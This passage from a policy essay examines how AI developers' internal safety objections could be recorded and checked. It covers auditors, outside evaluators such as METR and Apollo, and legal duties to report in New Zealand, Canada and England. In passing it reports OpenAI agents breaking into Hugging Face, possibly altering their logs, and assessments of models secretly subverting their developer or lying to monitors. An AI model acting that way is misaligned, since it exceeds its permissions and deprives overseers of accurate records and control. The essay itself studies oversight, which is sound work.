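The procedure would be too slow for AI launches. The NRC aims to decide a DPO within 135 business days and an appeal within another 77, or almost ten months in total. Anthropic could publish its next Risk Report before the official made the first decision. Non-concurrence would suit a launch better because it comes before the decision is final, though a developer would have to resolve each objection in days or weeks.

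The NRC is also a public agency, with an inspector general who can investigate reprisals. A developer that copied its forms would still need someone outside management to check that people weren't punished for using them.

### Legal exposure, leaks and candour

A developer's lawyers may well dislike a register, because the injured side in a US lawsuit can usually demand relevant internal documents. If a model helped someone carry out an attack, a dated warning from the company's head of testing would be powerful evidence that executives knew about the danger. Legal privilege protects requests for legal advice, but it wouldn't cover most safety objections.

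Some of this risk exists without the register, because staff already put their worries in emails and chat messages. The register could also help the company defend itself. An executive who read the warning, ordered another test and explained why the result was reassuring would look much more careful than one who never replied. Under SB 53, such a record might help show that the company's public statements about risk were reasonable and made in good faith.

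The law could also limit how people use the record. Most US states restrict how hospitals' internal reviews of their doctors can be used in lawsuits, partly so that reviewers will be frank. The NRC took a similar approach to licensing disputes in its November 2026 rule, which formally excludes nonpublic drafts and certain internal communications from the documents that parties must disclose, according to The National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026). A legislature could protect objection registers in the same way, but people harmed by a model might then lose some of the best evidence of what the company knew.

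Leaks are a bigger danger for a register of objections than for most records, because the register would collect the company's known weaknesses in one place. An objection might explain how to get past a safeguard or describe a secret feature of a model's design. Some governments require their legal officers to publish a report when they find illegality, but publishing every safety objection immediately could help attackers. A company could restrict each entry to the people who need it and publish a redacted version later. If it disclosed each redaction, as Anthropic's rule for Risk Reports requires, readers could at least see where something was missing.

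Staff may also write less candidly if they expect the public to read their objections. An engineer might leave out a colleague's mistake, soften a prediction that could turn out to be wrong, or raise the matter only in conversation. Others might file weak objections so that nobody can blame them later. The chief executive would then have to find the serious warning among dozens of defensive ones.

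A rough example shows how a loss of candour could make the published record less reliable. Suppose staff have a serious concern about 30% of launches, and the company publishes 90% of the concerns they write down. If they write down every concern, a launch with no published concern has about a 4% chance of a hidden one. If fear of publication makes them write down only half, that chance rises to about 19%.

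If a company's staff wrote down 90% of their concerns and it published only half of those, outsiders would be left with the same 19%. But its executives would hear about far more of the problems before launch. These figures are also invented, but they show that a company can publish a larger share of its written objections without telling the public any more.

Delaying publication of the objections might preserve some candour. The company could publish the number of objections at launch and their text, with names removed, a year or two later. This would give it time to fix a weakness before describing it in public, but outsiders would read the objections too late to use them to challenge the release.

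## Internal auditors, outside reviewers and embedded evaluators

A register is useful to the public only if someone independent can inspect it and report its contents. An internal auditor could do this as an employee who answers to the board. Outside reviewers are further from management but usually see only what the company sends them. Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work on the company's premises for a few weeks or months. Developers have mostly asked outsiders to examine models, so hardly any of these outsiders have had a reason to look for internal objections.

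### Internal audit

In December 2025, Gomez and colleagues described how a frontier developer could run an internal audit function. A chief audit executive would propose a plan for the coming months, the board would approve it, and the auditors would report their findings to the board. The company would employ and pay the auditors.

The auditors could examine the model itself, the systems around it (such as access controls and monitoring), or the company's governance. Audits of the model give the most direct evidence of danger, but they cost the most and go out of date quickly because people keep finding new ways around safeguards. Governance audits are the cheapest, and their results last longest because companies rarely change who may decide what. Checking whether a chief executive answered an objection before a launch would be a governance audit, so it should be one of the easier checks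 to make.

The company would also have to choose between its own staff and an outside firm. Its own staff can see secrets without creating a new route for leaks, but they work alongside the people they are checking. Gomez and colleagues favour a mixed arrangement because it is flexible. An internal chief audit executive brings in outside specialists, and the company gives each person a different level of access.

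An annual audit would be slow for this industry. The paper cites an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days, so each audit would cover roughly three launches after the fact. More frequent audits would take up more of the safety staff's time. A company could instead keep a small annual programme and order a quick review when someone contests a launch.

Access matters most when auditors are looking for objections. An auditor who sees only policies and organisation charts can confirm that a reporting channel exists, but needs incident records and staff interviews to learn whether anyone used it and what happened next. Gomez and colleagues count both as operational information, which is less sensitive than code or model internals, so a developer could grant access to them without exposing its most valuable secrets.

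Internal auditors usually report to the board, not the public. If the directors ignored an audit finding that managers had buried an objection, outsiders might never hear of it. The paper also notes that people with the right expertise are scarce, and that it is hard to stay independent in a fast-moving company still led by its founders.

It's hard to say which developers have such a function. Internal audit is standard at listed companies such as Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, but these four don't appear to have published audits of how they approve frontier models. Most developers in the SaferAI study scored zero on internal audit. OpenAI has not publicly described an internal audit of its Preparedness Framework. Anthropic promises a regular internal review of how it carries out its Responsible Scaling Policy, but the policy doesn't require the reviewers to be independent of the Responsible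 Scaling Officer (RSO), so this may not be an audit in the usual sense. Anthropic's stock-market listing will probably push it towards a proper audit department, though such departments tend to start by auditing the accounts.

Signatories to the EU's code of practice have another reason to create an internal audit team, because someone must report to the board or an equivalent body on whether their risk management is adequate. An internal audit team could do this, but the code allows other arrangements.

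### Anthropic's outside reviewers

Anthropic's policy contains unusually detailed rules for outside reviewers of its Risk Reports. The company chooses a reviewer after consulting its board, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) must approve the choice. Reviewers must know a lot about testing for dangerous capabilities, including how the tests can mislead. The reviewing organisation, the individual reviewers and their superiors can't have a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers and their superiors also can't be relatives, partners or housemates of anyone at the company. AI safety is a small field, so this rule on personal ties probably excludes more people than it would elsewhere.

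The policy doesn't set a fee, but it warns against choosing a team whose revenue and reputation depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies. METR, which has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports, accepts no payment for risk assessments, though developers give it free access to their models.

A reviewer receives the Risk Report within a week of the board and the trust, and Anthropic asks the reviewer to comment publicly within 30 days. Anthropic can remove only what the law forbids it to share or it must withhold to protect its legal rights. It expects to spend some time answering follow-up questions, but reviewers have no right to interview staff or see the internal feedback, so a reviewer could read the whole report without learning that an employee had disputed it.

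Reviewers must keep confidential information secret, but they can publicly criticise the report, the redactions and Anthropic's conduct during the review. A reviewer who asked for the internal feedback and didn't get it could say so in public.

Anthropic must commission a full outside review of a report only when the report covers a model that has crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research and the public version leaves out so much that readers can't meaningfully judge the conclusions. Anthropic itself decides whether a model has crossed the threshold. It is working towards regular outside review of other reports but hasn't promised it.

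The trust can also request a review of all or part of any Risk Report, a power Anthropic added in April 2026. This could be very useful to an objector because the trustees receive the internal feedback. If an engineer's comment worried them, they could have an outsider examine the passage she disputed. But the review can be private, and it would normally come after the chief executive and the RSO had approved the report. Anthropic hopes eventually to complete outside reviews before the board and the trust consider a report.

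In its published reviews of Anthropic's sabotage reports for Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.6, METR accepted that the risk was very low but questioned parts of the argument. METR also saw the stress-testing team's draft critique of the Opus 4.6 report, so an outside reviewer has read at least one internal challenge to a safety argument. Nobody has shown that Anthropic would share a critique that opposed a release.

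METR had less freedom when it reviewed OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights anyone can download. METR (2025) worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish. The review covered only whether OpenAI's methods could show that a malicious user might retrain the model to cross a danger threshold. METR's 17 recommendations reached OpenAI's researchers and its Safety Advisory Group (SAG), which advised on the launch.

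### How a check of procedure can miss a bad judgement

About once a year, Anthropic also pays for an outside check of whether it followed the main procedures in its policy. The check covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so the company can pass even if it has made a serious mistake.

Suppose a biologist at Anthropic comments on a draft Risk Report that the test questions were too easy to reveal what the model can do. The drafters leave the test results unchanged and send the report, with her comment, to the chief executive and the RSO. Both approve the report and pass everything to the board and the trust. Anthropic has followed every step, so the reviewer can find no fault, even if the biologist was right and the model is more dangerous than the report claims.

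In 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and found both kinds of problem. It had finished one round of tests three days late, which anyone could have caught by checking the dates. Some tests had also left out basic ways of getting a model's best performance, such as letting it try several times and keeping the best answer. This was potentially much more serious because it could make a model look less capable than it was, but a procedural reviewer would notice it only if the rules had required those techniques. Anthropic concluded that neither problem had created much risk.

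A procedural reviewer may still be more likely to find an objection than someone who reviews the science. To confirm that internal feedback reached the executives and directors, the reviewer needs to see the feedback or some record of its delivery. The same applies to reports of noncompliance, which Anthropic must document. However, the policy doesn't require executives to answer the feedback, so an unanswered objection wouldn't count as a breach. The policy also doesn't require Anthropic to publish the reviewer's findings.

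### The September pledges and the November agreements

In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to bring in independent evaluators with employee-level access, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. A month later, METR proposed what access people studying an unreleased model should have. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), an evaluator would ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure, including the training code, as an employee studying similar questions.

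OpenAI had already tried a version of this from 21 July to 11 August, when METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to test its system for monitoring agents, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The researchers could see internal code and documentation and speak to some technical staff. OpenAI had them accompanied on site and gave them devices that never left the building. It received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary that OpenAI could redact. The evaluators couldn't independently disclose the redactions, so readers could not tell how much was missing.

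In November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The published terms differ considerably:

| Assessor | What it examines | Time | Contact with staff | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would notice | Four months, with a team of six | Employees OpenAI has approved | Two reports, after redactions |
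| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Unclear | Unclear | Findings, after redactions |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027 | Researchers OpenAI has approved | Findings, but nothing about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Unclear | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers | Some findings as the work continues |

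OpenAI chose the four organisations and, according to Mother Jones, in many cases approves each member of their teams. METR's usual policy rules out payment, but it's unclear what the other three receive. Goodfire's position is especially odd for an independent assessor because its main audience is OpenAI's researchers. thezvi thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work, though he also cites a report that Goodfire turned down a possible OpenAI takeover worth more than $5 billion.

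METR can set its own priorities within the training run it studies, sample from intermediate versions of the model, and read records of suspicious behaviour. But OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that the assessment is narrower than METR proposed in October. A second METR assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, still depends on agreement about its scope.

As thezvi points out, none of the four assessments tests whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. The planned second stage of Transluce's work comes closest, because OpenAI intends to share information about how test results inform release decisions. If that includes the SAG's recommendations, Transluce could compare them with what OpenAI did. But "information" could also mean a summary written by management, which wouldn't help much.

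### Apollo's terms

Apollo Research has argued that outsiders should assess how a model develops during training as well as the finished version. It wants assessors to examine, among other things, how the developer responded to warning signs. This would often lead them to an internal objection, because a researcher who sees a model misbehaving has to persuade someone to act.

The November agreement gives Apollo some of this material. It can examine records of when OpenAI intervened in training, along with behaviour that the company's monitors flagged. It will use them to assess four claims:

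- training did not reward the model for subversion, meaning secretly working against its developer
- strong tests do not bring out subversion
- models have not attempted subversion while OpenAI's staff were using them
- OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind any subversion.

OpenAI limits Apollo's access to particular models and periods as well as to these claims, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI may withhold material if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property, but it has agreed not to withhold material merely because it is unfavourable. The promise is useful, but Apollo can't inspect the withheld material, so it will often have to take OpenAI's word for the reason.

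OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo may talk to, although Apollo can suggest names. NPR reports that if someone else approaches Apollo's assessors, the assessors must bring OpenAI in before any substantive conversation. An engineer therefore could not tell Apollo in confidence that her manager had ignored a warning without OpenAI learning that she had made contact. After the October dismissals, many employees would probably decide not to contact Apollo.

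Suppose OpenAI has approved the engineer, and she tells Apollo that she warned against continuing a training run because the model was hiding its behaviour. Apollo can't publish her account without OpenAI's attestation or independent proof.

If OpenAI declined to attest and Apollo disclosed the refusal, readers might still not know whether the refusal concerned an engineer's serious warning or a minor technical detail. Apollo could find evidence of the warning without an attestation by locating the engineer's memo in the training records, but OpenAI could ask Apollo to redact that evidence if the memo contained confidential information.

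There are good reasons for a rule like this. People misremember conversations, and an employee may know only part of the story. It would be unfair to the company if an assessor published an accusation that nobody had checked. An attestation also puts the company's position on record, and the company could breach SB 53 if it knowingly made a false attestation about compliance with its own framework.

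But the rule makes an oral objection much harder to report than a written one, and people often raise concerns in meetings. It would be fairer if Apollo could publish a disputed account, label it as unconfirmed and print OpenAI's reply beside it. The engineer's colleagues could then judge whether the account matched what they had seen. Under the current terms, she would do well to put her objection in a record that Apollo is likely to examine.

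### Criticism and defence of the agreements

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack. She argued that employees help outsiders find their blind spots. Access to Slack would also help assessors find objections, because staff often voice doubts there before writing a formal memo, if they write one at all. Tomek Korbak, one of the three dismissed researchers, argued that embedded auditing can't achieve its aims if OpenAI hires the auditors to do one specific job.

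OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no established standards yet and that it expects the relationships to deepen. Its spokesperson said assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list and can seek official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, said the assessors would have deep access to sensitive tools and models that matter for checking the main safety claims.

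The lack of standards is only a partial excuse. MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a framework with four levels of assurance, published in January 2026 by AVERI, an auditing institute led by the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage. METR also had recent experience of a broader exercise, and in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) it thanks Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for more direct access to non-public information and more editorial independence than in its earlier work.

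The risk of leaks justifies controlled devices and careful redaction. It is a weaker reason to stop an assessor from privately asking an employee whether she objected to a launch, because her answer needn't include anything about the model's design.

Critics and defenders of the pilots partly agree. thezvi thinks OpenAI chose credible partners for valuable investigations, and that the pilots would be a good first step if broader access followed. OpenAI accepted the pilots voluntarily, although it has cited its commitments under the White House Accord. The public could learn a good deal about OpenAI's models from the assessments but almost nothing about how executives treated dissent.

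### The Hugging Face investigation

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, METR called for independent investigations of why such incidents happen. It wanted investigators to examine whether particular training runs had encouraged the behaviour and whether the developer's fixes would work. METR acknowledged that a full investigation could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder.

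In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood describe how OpenAI's initial offer of two days for the investigation grew to six days over three visits. OpenAI didn't pay METR for the assessment but provided about $400,000 worth of free model use, which the investigators needed to analyse the data.

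The investigators received more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. They asked to meet people who were investigating the incident, and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. For their first two visits, they relied on about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they noted in a draft that this left gaps, OpenAI supplied a much larger set chosen by a simpler search.

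They used the larger set to test whether the record was complete. They picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. They estimated that the agents in their transcripts wrote well over 95% of the relevant messages. Checking an objector's receipts against a register works the same way, because an item removed from one record may leave a trace in another. An investigator of dissent could similarly sample worried Slack messages and check whether the formal record mentions them.

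But the investigators had to request data from OpenAI and couldn't take it directly from the company's infrastructure. They couldn't question the main model involved, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. They also relied on the company's word for some facts. For example, OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and the investigators could report only that they had seen no sign of redaction.

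The investigators also couldn't rule out that agents had altered some of the logs, though they thought extensive tampering was unlikely. The transcripts were so long that other AI agents had to do much of the reading. The investigators caught these analysis agents making mistakes, and weren't confident they would have noticed if the agents had lied.

The scope left out even more. The investigators answered seven agreed questions about what the agents did and why. The agreement excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, and whether the company's own investigation and planned fixes were any good. Wijk and colleagues therefore couldn't establish who at OpenAI had known about the earlier warning signs, or whether anybody had argued for stopping the tests. Even if one of the nine researchers had confirmed reports that executives were warned about poor monitoring,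 that would have been outside the report's questions.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the published version, apart from the general scope and terms of the work. The private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public one. The two sides worked out wording to mark the redactions, and the public report opens with a statement that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions. These terms were considerably better than those of the monitoring pilot during the same weeks.

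The report also describes a pressure that affects evaluators even when they take no money. METR needs developers to keep inviting it in. Its staff knew that a harsh report might discourage other companies from admitting investigators after an incident, and they write that this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction. They stand by their conclusions, but an evaluator who depends on invitations has a reason not to press too hard for records that a company would rather keep private.

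### Audits and document demands backed by law

A legal power to demand records would let outsiders review a developer without being invited. SB 53 makes large developers disclose how much they used outside evaluators, but it doesn't require an audit.

Illinois's SB 315 has brought third-party audits into the debate. Whether an audit under such a law would reveal an objection depends on what the auditor must examine. An auditor who has to check only whether a developer followed its published framework might never look at a disagreement that the framework let executives settle as they liked. Anyone relying on SB 315 would need to check whether its current text gives auditors the right to see records of how executives reached their decisions and to interview staff without a manager present.

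Two California bills took other approaches in their 2025 versions, which the legislature could have changed in 2026. SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI models, and would have given certified developers some protection from lawsuits. A certifier could have required access to internal objections, but a developer that disliked this condition could have chosen a less strict certifier or gone without certification. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and created a way to report their misconduct. This might have discouraged auditors from hiding objections, but it wouldn't have helped them find any.

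The European Commission has much stronger powers under the AI Act. Acting through its AI Office, it can require the developer of a general-purpose model to provide its safety documentation and any other information needed to assess whether the developer complies with the law. It can also evaluate the model and appoint independent experts to help. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for refusing a request or giving a misleading answer.

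The AI Office could probably obtain an internal memo warning that a release left a serious risk unaddressed, because the memo would clearly be relevant to whether the developer had met its duty to reduce such risks. But the office has to specify what information it wants. If it asked only for test results, the developer could comply fully without mentioning the memo. The office could learn what to request from a tip through its anonymous channel, and a numbered register of objections would let it request all those about a particular launch. The public might still not see the memo, because officials have to protect trade secrets and other confidential information.

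A lawsuit can force a company to disclose even more. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face breach as one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control" and accused the company of having a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. To support that accusation, his lawyers have good reason to ask for warnings that staff gave before the incidents and for the executives' replies. If the case goes far enough, they can normally demand relevant documents and question employees under oath, including those OpenAI has not put on an approved list. OpenAI could ask the court to keep sensitive material sealed, and a settlement could end the evidence-gathering early.

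## Government legal officers who must report illegality

California's lawyers can demand OpenAI's internal warnings because the state sued the company. In some countries, a statute requires one of the government's own legal officers to formally record a warning, even without a lawsuit. New Zealand, Canada and England have each had a duty like this for more than 30 years. New Zealand's has led to 105 public reports. Canada's led to none in the first 35 years of its constitutional charter, and nobody seems to have counted the reports in England.

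### New Zealand's reports to Parliament

The *New Zealand Bill of Rights Act 1990* protects rights such as voting and free expression, but courts can't strike down a statute that breaches them, and Parliament can knowingly pass one. Section 7 requires the Attorney-General to tell the House of Representatives about any provision in a bill that "appears to be inconsistent" with those rights. The Attorney-General must do this on the day a government bill is introduced, or as soon as practicable for any other bill.

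*The Attorney-General's Reporting Function under Section 7*, a 2005 briefing from the New Zealand Ministry of Justice, describes how officials check bills for the Attorney-General. A minister submits the final bill at least two weeks before the meeting of the cabinet committee that clears bills for introduction. The ministry's lawyers check it and advise the Attorney-General in writing a week later. If they find an inconsistency, they attach a draft report for the Attorney-General to sign. The Crown Law Office checks the ministry's own bills, so the ministry doesn't judge its own work. A minister who submits a bill late normally has to wait for a later committee meeting.

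The Attorney-General can disagree with this advice and decline to report. Steven Price, a media lawyer, writes that an Attorney-General appears to have done so over a controversial bill on ownership of the foreshore and seabed (Price, in *Bill of Yeah Rights*). Outsiders have some chance of noticing, because the ministry has published most of its advice since 2003. But the Attorney-General can keep advice private, and Parker wrote that the country's freedom of information law didn't apply to him as Attorney-General (Parker, 2022, in *Official Information Act request*).

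A report is public and goes to the whole House, but it does not stop the bill. According to the New Zealand Human Rights Commission's *Submission to the CAT in relation to NZ’s 6th periodic review*, Parliament's rules have since 2014 also sent every report to a select committee, a group of MPs who examine the bill in detail. The report covers only the bill as introduced. In 2005 the ministry had no formal process for checking later amendments, and it never saw most of them.

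The New Zealand Ministry of Justice keeps a list of the bills that Attorneys-General have reported. In May 2026 it contained 105 bills, 53 of them government bills. The list doesn't show what happened to them, but Price quotes a tally that the justice minister gave in November 2010. By then there had been 57 reports, and 51 of the bills had reached an outcome:

- Parliament had passed 20 without fixing the problem.
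- It had passed 10 after amending them to fix it.
- The other 21 had failed, or their sponsors had withdrawn them.

The failed bills are weak evidence that a report can make a difference, because bills from outside the government often fail anyway. The 10 amended bills are better evidence. Still, most reported government bills became law. *Attorney-general must follow own advice*, an Otago Daily Times opinion article from around the same time, put the share at 90%.

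### The 2025 electoral bill

In July 2025 Attorney-General Judith Collins reported on her own government's changes to the electoral system. Her *Report of the Attorney-General under the New Zealand Bill of Rights Act* found problems with a ban on voting by all sentenced prisoners, the ban's application to people who had already committed their offences, a new enrolment deadline and a redrafted bribery offence.

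The government had defended the prisoner ban as a response to breaches of civic responsibility. Collins replied that losing the vote would depend more on timing than on what a person had done. Someone serving one month for a minor offence would lose the vote if that month included election day, while a murderer released on parole a few weeks earlier could vote.

Collins found the enrolment deadline harder to judge. New Zealanders could previously enrol up to and on election day, but the bill required them to enrol at least 13 days before, because the government wanted to speed up the official count. She accepted that this was an important aim and that the deadline would help achieve it. But there were other ways to speed up the count that would disenfranchise fewer people, such as a deadline three, five or seven days before the election. She indicated that the government's version could directly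 or indirectly disenfranchise 100,000 or more people, according to RNZ's *Christopher Luxon defends voting changes after Judith Collins raises problems* (2025).

The University of Auckland's *Planned voting changes could be a civic rights breach* (2025) points out that Collins was a senior member of the governing National Party. No statute protects an Attorney-General who embarrasses the government, and the prime minister can replace one at any time. But the duty itself gives some protection. When a radio programme asked the prime minister, Christopher Luxon, about the report, he said that Collins had a statutory responsibility to check legislation. He could disagree with her without treating her as disloyal, because the law required her to speak once she had reached her conclusion.

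The government went ahead with the bill, and a select committee backed it with some amendments in November (RNZ, 2025). Parliament then put it through two of its remaining stages under urgency and passed it on 17 December (RNZ, *Electoral Amendment Bill passes its third reading in Parliament*, 2025). It came into force three days later (International IDEA, 2025).

An earlier Attorney-General had reported a very similar prisoner ban in 2010. Parliament passed that ban too, but the High Court later endorsed the report's reasons, and Parliament eventually repealed the ban. Fifteen years after the 2010 report, Collins could quote it against her own colleagues. The duty to report didn't stop them from making what she considered the same mistake, but it left a public record that they knew about the objection.

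### Canada's "credible argument" test

Section 4.1 of Canada's Department of Justice Act is worded much like New Zealand's section 7. The Minister of Justice must examine every government bill and report to the House of Commons any inconsistency with the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms. The report would be public but wouldn't stop the bill. Neither the minister nor the lawyers who give the advice have special protection.

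The section doesn't define how sure the minister has to be. The government holds that she must report a bill only if there is no credible argument that it is consistent with the Charter. Its lawyers have described a credible argument as one made in good faith that could succeed in court. By March 2018, no minister had reported a bill under this test, according to the Canadian Civil Liberties Association's *Federal Court of Appeal set a disturbingly low bar*.

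Edgar Schmidt, who drafted legislation at the Department of Justice, thought the department's test for reporting bills was unlawful. According to what seems to be a newspaper article reposted by CyberSmokeBlog (2016), his supervisors told him that he could find a credible argument for a bill even if he estimated its chance of surviving a court challenge at below 5%. Schmidt thought the minister should report any bill that was more likely than not to breach the Charter. He sued the government in December 2012, asking the Federal Court to declare that the department had misread the law.

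Canadian newspapers reported early in 2013 that the department had suspended Schmidt without pay soon after he filed the case. When he lost his appeal in 2018, Guly (2018), in *Former federal justice lawyer Schmidt accuses department of ‘doublespeak’ after losing appeal*, called him a former government lawyer. It isn't clear whether he resigned, retired or lost his job. Section 4.1 could not have helped him, because it requires the minister to report and has no provision for an employee who thinks the minister is neglecting that duty.

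Justice Simon Noël ruled against Schmidt in *Schmidt v. Canada (Attorney General)* (2016). He held that the ordinary meaning of the statutory wording supported the government. He also thought Parliament had a crucial role in identifying breaches of rights and shouldn't pass that job to the minister. Schmidt told Canadian Lawyer, in *Former DOJ lawyer calls for amendments after losing Charter challenge*, that leaving ministers free to do things they believe are unconstitutional creates needless tension between the branches of government.

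In *Schmidt v. Canada (Attorney General)* (2018), the Federal Court of Appeal found the minister's reading both reasonable and correct. The court reasoned that constitutional law is often uncertain and that the minister has to judge a bill early, as Law Times' *Report need be made only when no credible argument* summarises. In the court's view, she could responsibly report a bill only if it was so deficient that nobody could credibly defend it. The Supreme Court of Canada (2019) declined to hear a further appeal and ordered Schmidt to pay costs.

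The court's concern about reliability was reasonable. If a minister reported every bill that might fail, MPs would find it hard to tell a serious problem from a lawyer's caution. But the minister could describe the uncertainty in her report. Collins's report, for example, explains which parts of the government's case she accepted and where it failed, so MPs could reach their own view.

### How the threshold affects the record

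Suppose government lawyers think three bills have a 70%, a 40% and a 4% chance of surviving a challenge. Under Schmidt's test, the minister reports the last two. Under the test his supervisors apparently described, she may report none of them, and Parliament would then not learn that her lawyers expect two of the three to fail.

New Zealand and Canada also treat missing evidence differently. In 2022 New Zealand's Attorney-General had no information that could justify a limit on rights in a bill from an individual MP. He reported the limit because he couldn't consider it justified, according to the blog No Right Turn (2022). In Canada, the courts treated the uncertainty at this early stage as a reason for the minister not to report.

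By about 2005, New Zealand's Attorneys-General had made 35 reports and Canada's justice ministers none. Hiebert, in *Rights-Vetting in New Zealand and Canada*, stresses that both groups applied similar legal criteria. She thinks neither outcome serves the purpose of checking bills for their effect on rights very well. One problem in Canada is that MPs learn almost nothing from a minister's silence. New Zealand's MPs do get a warning, but they often pass the bill anyway.

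The difference probably has other causes besides the threshold. Almost half of New Zealand's reports concern bills from outside the government, which Canada's section 4.1 doesn't cover, so the fairer comparison is between 53 reports on government bills in New Zealand and none in Canada. Canadian courts can also strike down a law that breaches the Charter, whereas New Zealand's government can admit a breach and keep the law. A Canadian minister who reported her own government's bill would give its opponents a strong argument in court, so she has more reason to fix the bill quietly or drop it.

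Quiet repairs can't fully explain the lack of reports in Canada. In *R v Lloyd* (2016), the Supreme Court of Canada struck down a mandatory prison sentence for some drug offences that Parliament had introduced four years earlier. The minister hadn't reported the bill, so a bill could pass this check without comment and still breach the Charter. That doesn't necessarily mean anyone broke section 4.1, because the government may have had a credible argument that lost in court.

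Section 4.2 of the same act, which Parliament added in 2018, requires the minister to publish a statement on how each government bill could affect Charter rights. This is a clear improvement in transparency, but the minister doesn't have to say whether the bill is consistent with the Charter. MPs can therefore read about the possible effects on rights without learning that the government's own lawyers expect the bill to fail a Charter challenge.

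### England's monitoring officers

Every council in England must appoint a monitoring officer, often its most senior lawyer. Under section 5 of the *Local Government and Housing Act 1989*, the officer must write a report if it appears that a proposal, decision or omission by the council has broken the law or is likely to. The duty covers committees and individual staff as well as the full council. The officer first consults the council's most senior manager and its chief finance officer as far as practicable, but doesn't need their agreement.

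The officer also has an unusual right to resources. Under the original text of the 1989 act, the council must provide the staff and accommodation that the officer considers sufficient for the job. The council therefore can't lawfully weaken the check by deciding for itself that one part-time assistant is enough.

Unlike the reports in New Zealand and Canada, a monitoring officer's report temporarily stops the decision:

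1. The officer sends a copy to every councillor.
2. The council must meet to consider the report within 21 days.
3. Nobody may carry out the disputed decision until the end of the first working day after the council has finished considering it.

If the disputed decision belongs to the council's executive (its leader and cabinet, or an elected mayor), the executive considers the report. It must state in writing what it will do and why, and send this reply to all councillors. Council papers are usually public, but the council can withhold confidential parts.

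The officer can delay the decision but not veto it, because the council can hear the officer's concerns and still go ahead. But anyone affected by the decision can ask a court to overturn it, and they would already have a report in which the council's own lawyer judged it probably illegal. Councillors who ignored the report would therefore be taking a considerable risk.

Even the prospect of a report can delay a decision. On 10 February 2022, councillors in Basildon, in Essex, passed an emergency motion to withdraw the plan that set out where developers could build homes. Paul Burkinshaw, the monitoring officer, had warned them about it at the meeting. He then wrote to every councillor about his duty under section 5, and the council put the withdrawal on hold, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Decision by council to withdraw local plan put on hold*. The delay gave councillors time to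 consider his advice, but the decision was still theirs, and they withdrew the plan the following month.

### The protection that England weakened in 2015

A monitoring officer may have to accuse the people who employ her of breaking the law, so the rules on dismissing her matter. Until 2015, a council couldn't discipline her unless an independent person had investigated the case and recommended disciplinary action. The council and the officer had to agree on the investigator, and if they couldn't, the government chose one. Councillors who wanted to remove an officer over an unwelcome report would have had to convince this outsider first.

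Ministers argued that this process was slow and expensive, and that councils often paid officers to leave instead. New regulations abolished the process in May 2015. The full council now votes on whether to dismiss the officer. Before voting, it must consider the advice of a panel that includes at least two independent people, the results of any investigation, and what the officer says in her defence, but it can reject the panel's advice.

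Independent reviewers can therefore advise on a dismissal but no longer block it, and the councillors whose decision the officer called illegal can vote to dismiss her. She still has more protection than most employees, because the council leader can't dismiss her alone, the vote takes time, and the panel's advice would help her if she sued for unfair dismissal.

The statutory procedure also now covers only dismissal. A council can give a monitoring officer a lesser penalty, such as a formal warning, without following the procedure, although her contract may require an independent investigation. In 2019 the Committee on Standards in Public Life, which advises the UK government on ethics, recommended extending the protection to all disciplinary action. The government agreed in principle in 2022.

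No national count of section 5 reports appears to exist, so it is hard to tell whether officers wrote fewer of them after 2015. A simple count could also mislead. The Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman handles complaints from residents, and its *Manual for Councils* explains that a monitoring officer must also report to the council whenever the ombudsman finds the council at fault. Most reports in such a count might therefore concern routine complaints about services, with only a few challenging a decision that councillors wanted to carry out. The count would also miss cases like Basildon's if the officer's letter was enough and no formal report followed.

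### What AI developers could copy

No developer appears to require its safety officer to tell anyone outside the company about a release that breaks the company's own rules. California's SB 53 protects staff who report certain dangers to the state but does not require them to report. A safety officer who speaks up therefore does so by choice, and colleagues can hold that choice against her. If the company's rules or a statute required her to report, she could say, as Luxon said of Collins, that she was only doing her job.

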